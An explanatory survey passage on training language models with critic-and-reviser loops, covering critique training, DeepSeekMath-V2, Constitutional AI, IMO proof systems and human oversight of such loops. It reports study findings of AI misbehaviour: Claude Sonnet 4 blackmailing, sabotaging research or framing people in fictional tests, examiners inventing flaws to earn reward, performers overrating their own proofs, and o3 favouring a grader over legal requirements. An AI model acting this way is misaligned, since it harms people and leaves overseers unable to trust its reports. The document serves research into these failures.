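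A performer can also learn to use outside feedback. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024) trains a performer with an automated critic that flags errors, such as text that is too long or ends with the wrong word. The performer's reward is its highest score at any point in the conversation. The skill of using feedback is meant to carry over to rules not seen in training.

### Training an examiner to write useful critiques

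A critique is hard to grade directly, but a program can often grade the revision that follows it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train Qwen2.5-Coder as an examiner of computer programs.

In the first stage, the examiner wrote critiques using prompts that included the results of running each program, then learned to write the same critiques without those results, which the finished examiner doesn't need. In the second stage, it wrote several critiques of each program, and the performer revised the program once for each critique. A critique earned a reward if the revision passed all the tests, and the training compared it with the other critiques of the same program.

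The table gives the percentage of problems solved on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Without an examiner, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% and GPT-4o solved 20.6%.

| Examiner | Qwen performer, one critique | Qwen performer, five | GPT-4o performer, one critique | GPT-4o performer, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 8.4 | 9.2 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
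| Trained Qwen | 11.8 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 25.5 |

The trained examiner helped even GPT-4o, which is a stronger programmer than the examiner. All three examiners had the same limit on rounds, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain why the trained one did better than the other two. But the main comparison doesn't test writing the same number of programs from scratch, so it can't show whether the critiques were worth the extra computation.

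The two stages taught the examiner different skills. Its judgment of programs improved mostly in the first stage, from 61.2 to 68.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives passing and failing programs equal weight. The second stage raised the score only to 69.1. But after the first stage, the examiner still had not learned to write advice that the performer could use, and its critiques led the performer to break nearly as many programs as it fixed.

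The trained examiner's critiques also led to bigger changes. Revised programs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for self-critique, on a measure where identical programs score 1. This may have helped counter the anchoring that Verma found in program repair. Gains were smaller on two other programming tests, and on one, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained Qwen examiner than with the trained one.

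Writing can't be checked by running tests, so *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to produce the reward. That model read the request, first draft, critique and revision together, then scored whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the performer followed the critique and whether the criticized aspect of the text improved.

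The performer and examiner both started as Qwen3-8B. First drafts scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks scored by a model. Second drafts scored 2.78 points higher when the performer received the trained examiner's critique of its draft, 0.97 higher with no critique, and 0.55 higher with a critique of a different text, so most of the improvement depended on the critique's content. Critiques from gpt-oss-120B, which is about 15 times as large and was not trained as an examiner, raised the score by 1.49 points.

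### Training both together

As a performer improves, its mistakes become subtler, and an examiner trained on its earlier mistakes may miss them. To address this for mathematical proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training the performer and training the examiner in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

1. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the examiner earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs.
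2. This left a loophole, because the examiner could give a flawed proof the right score and still invent the flaws. The researchers trained a second examiner, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Its rating became part of the first examiner's reward.
3. The performer learned to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score made up 76% of its reward, and the honesty and accuracy of the assessment made up 24%.
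4. The improved performer wrote new proofs, which became training material for the next version of the examiner.

The third step rewards the performer for assessing its own proofs accurately. A worthless proof that the performer rates as perfect receives a reward of 0. The same proof with an accurate description of its flaws receives 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Before this training, the performer tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate examiner easily found flaws.

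The meta-verifier's average rating of the examiner's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the examiner's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied part of the reward, so some of this rise could come from critiques tailored to its ratings. The competition results are better evidence, because mathematicians marked those proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It could write and revise proofs for up to 16 rounds, with 64 checks of each proof, so these scores reflect the combined effect of training and a very large search.

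Kim and colleagues also alternated between training the performer and training the examiner for three rounds. Their performer's first drafts scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 when they trained the examiner only once. On 50 tasks, human judges preferred the text from alternating training 36 times and the other text 5 times, with most of the rest tied.

### Turning revisions into training data

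The performer achieved the 76.72 score without an examiner. Kim and colleagues had paired each first draft with a revision that a judge preferred, then trained the performer to favour the revision. A trained performer can therefore save its users from having to run the loop.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI established the use of revisions as training data. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the requests and final revisions, leaving out the critiques and principles. The model learned to give answers like the revisions directly.

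In a second stage, the model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose the one that better fitted one of the principles. These choices were used to train a preference model to predict which answer an evaluator would favour, and its scores became the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained with human judgments about harm. People still supplied the judgments about helpfulness.

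Anthropic still uses written principles in training. In a January 2026 post, the company says Claude uses its constitution, a long document describing how the model should behave, to write example conversations and rank possible responses for training future models.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one such rewriting step. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. They then built a training set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. Claude wrote a first response, then reviewed the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt and rewrote the response to fit that section.

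The model still misbehaved 19% of the time after training on first responses that had not gone through this last step. Kutasov and colleagues report that the rewriting reduced this rate by a factor of 19. The comparison doesn't show how much the review itself contributed, because the first responses were written with only a general instruction to follow the constitution. They might have needed less rewriting if the model writing them had seen the relevant section from the start.

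OpenAI's deliberative alignment also trains models to apply written policies. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a model reasons about the relevant safety policies before it answers, a reward model filters the results, and the remaining examples are used for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning often follows. The reward model acts as the examiner, but it only selects answers and does not send them back for revision.

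A loop's records can train examiners as well as performers. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-writing loop with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and kept 414,890 examples. These included about 59,000 proofs, 68,000 revisions, 236,000 assessments of proofs and 52,000 checks of assessments. Fine-tuning on these examples produced one of the models in the system they entered in the 2026 IMO.

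### Loops in working systems

The system built by Moshkov and colleagues took part officially in the IMO, where human graders marked its proofs. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

For each problem, three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote a total of 384 proofs. Two of those versions then each judged every proof eight times, without a reference solution. A proof passed only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If none passed, the system took up to 16 of the best proofs, added the examiners' criticisms and requested 192 revisions, for up to eight rounds. The system then scored proofs again to choose which one to submit.

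This examiner is strict by design. In a test on 300 proofs, which three models from other companies judged right or wrong, it accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. A right proof was about 17 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The untrained version of Nemotron accepted 31.6% of wrong proofs and rejected 22.8% of right ones, so a right proof was only 2.4 times as likely to pass. A false acceptance ends the search, but false rejections matter less here than in an ordinary loop because a rejected proof stays in the pool and the system can still submit it.

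Revision probably helped more than extra first attempts would have. With one trained version of the model, a round of 128 revisions raised the number of practice problems with an accepted proof from 7 to 12 out of 30. In a separate comparison, doubling the first attempts from 128 to 256 raised it only from 13 to 14. The two tests used different acceptance rules and did not equalize total compute, so this is only rough evidence. The whole competition run generated 2.31 billion tokens, far more than would be justified for most uses.

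Other systems pair the model examiner with a checker that accepts only valid proofs. *Magenta* (2026) writes its proofs in the formal language Lean, whose checker doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, or whether the formal proof covers everything argued in ordinary language. A model therefore compares the formal and ordinary-language versions, and a solution counts as complete only if it passes both checks.

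For coding agents, Kwok and colleagues use a separate model to choose among several finished attempts. The model scores pairs of attempts against written criteria and averages over its likely scores, which separates attempts that would tie if it gave only the most likely one. Their system completed 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, and 78.2% of those in SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems. These results measure selection, because the model's criticisms do not go back to the agent for another try. Kwok and colleagues also offer extensions for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

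Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) comes closest to the original performer and examiner loop. It is a short program for developers to adapt, in which one model call writes an answer and another returns "PASS", "NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT" or "FAIL" with feedback. Anthropic recommends the design for tasks with clear criteria where feedback demonstrably improves the answers. The page gives no measurements of the design's effect.

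Its worked example shows two risks. The task is to write a simple data structure whose operations all run in constant time. The examiner agrees that the first draft does this but sends it back for missing documentation, type labels and error handling. Only the examiner's prompt mentioned style, so a fuller first prompt for the performer might have avoided the extra round. The examiner can pass a program only when it has no further suggestions, and the loop has no turn limit, so an examiner that always finds something to improve could keep the loop running indefinitely.

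### Can people oversee the process?

Written rules make the aims of training easier to inspect. Bai and colleagues contrast their short list of principles with the usual tens of thousands of human preference judgments, which nobody can read and summarise. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, so that outsiders can examine and debate it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it.

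Even when people can read an examiner's rules, it may be hard to check whether the examiner applied them correctly. Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with explanations of its reasons, because models can apply specific rules badly in situations the writers did not foresee. It acknowledges that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps a few for the most serious dangers. With the broader explanations, an auditor has to decide what the document implies before judging whether an examiner followed it.

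Critiques also give auditors something to read, but a convincing critique may not be accurate. For example, the loophole that Shao and colleagues closed had allowed invented flaws, which an auditor who looked only at scores would have missed. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

An examiner's errors can also spread through training. In the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, models labelled all the new proofs without human graders. A proof got full marks if repeated checks found no genuine flaw. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if every check missed a flaw, the flawed proof would enter the training data with full marks, and the next examiner would learn to accept the flaw.

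Kutasov and colleagues found that a poor examiner made training less effective. When a model filtered out examples of bad behaviour, training on the rest lowered Claude's rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, which they attribute to the preference model being a poor judge of good behaviour in those situations.

The performer may also learn to please the grader at the expense of other authorities. To test this, OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that graders favoured one way of writing code while European Union law required another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. OpenAI then compared the copies' code to measure how far they followed the grader. Versions of the o3 model saved later in reinforcement learning sided with the grader more often than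 earlier ones.

Adding more model examiners doesn't remove the need for human checks. At the IMO, Nemotron's own examiners and the three outside models each estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from the two problems the system failed to solve, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share. In their earlier test, the three Nemotron versions gave full marks in all 24 judgments to a proof that a counterexample refutes. People who audit a loop should therefore sample the answers it accepts as well as those it rejects, because accepted answers get no further revision and may become training data.
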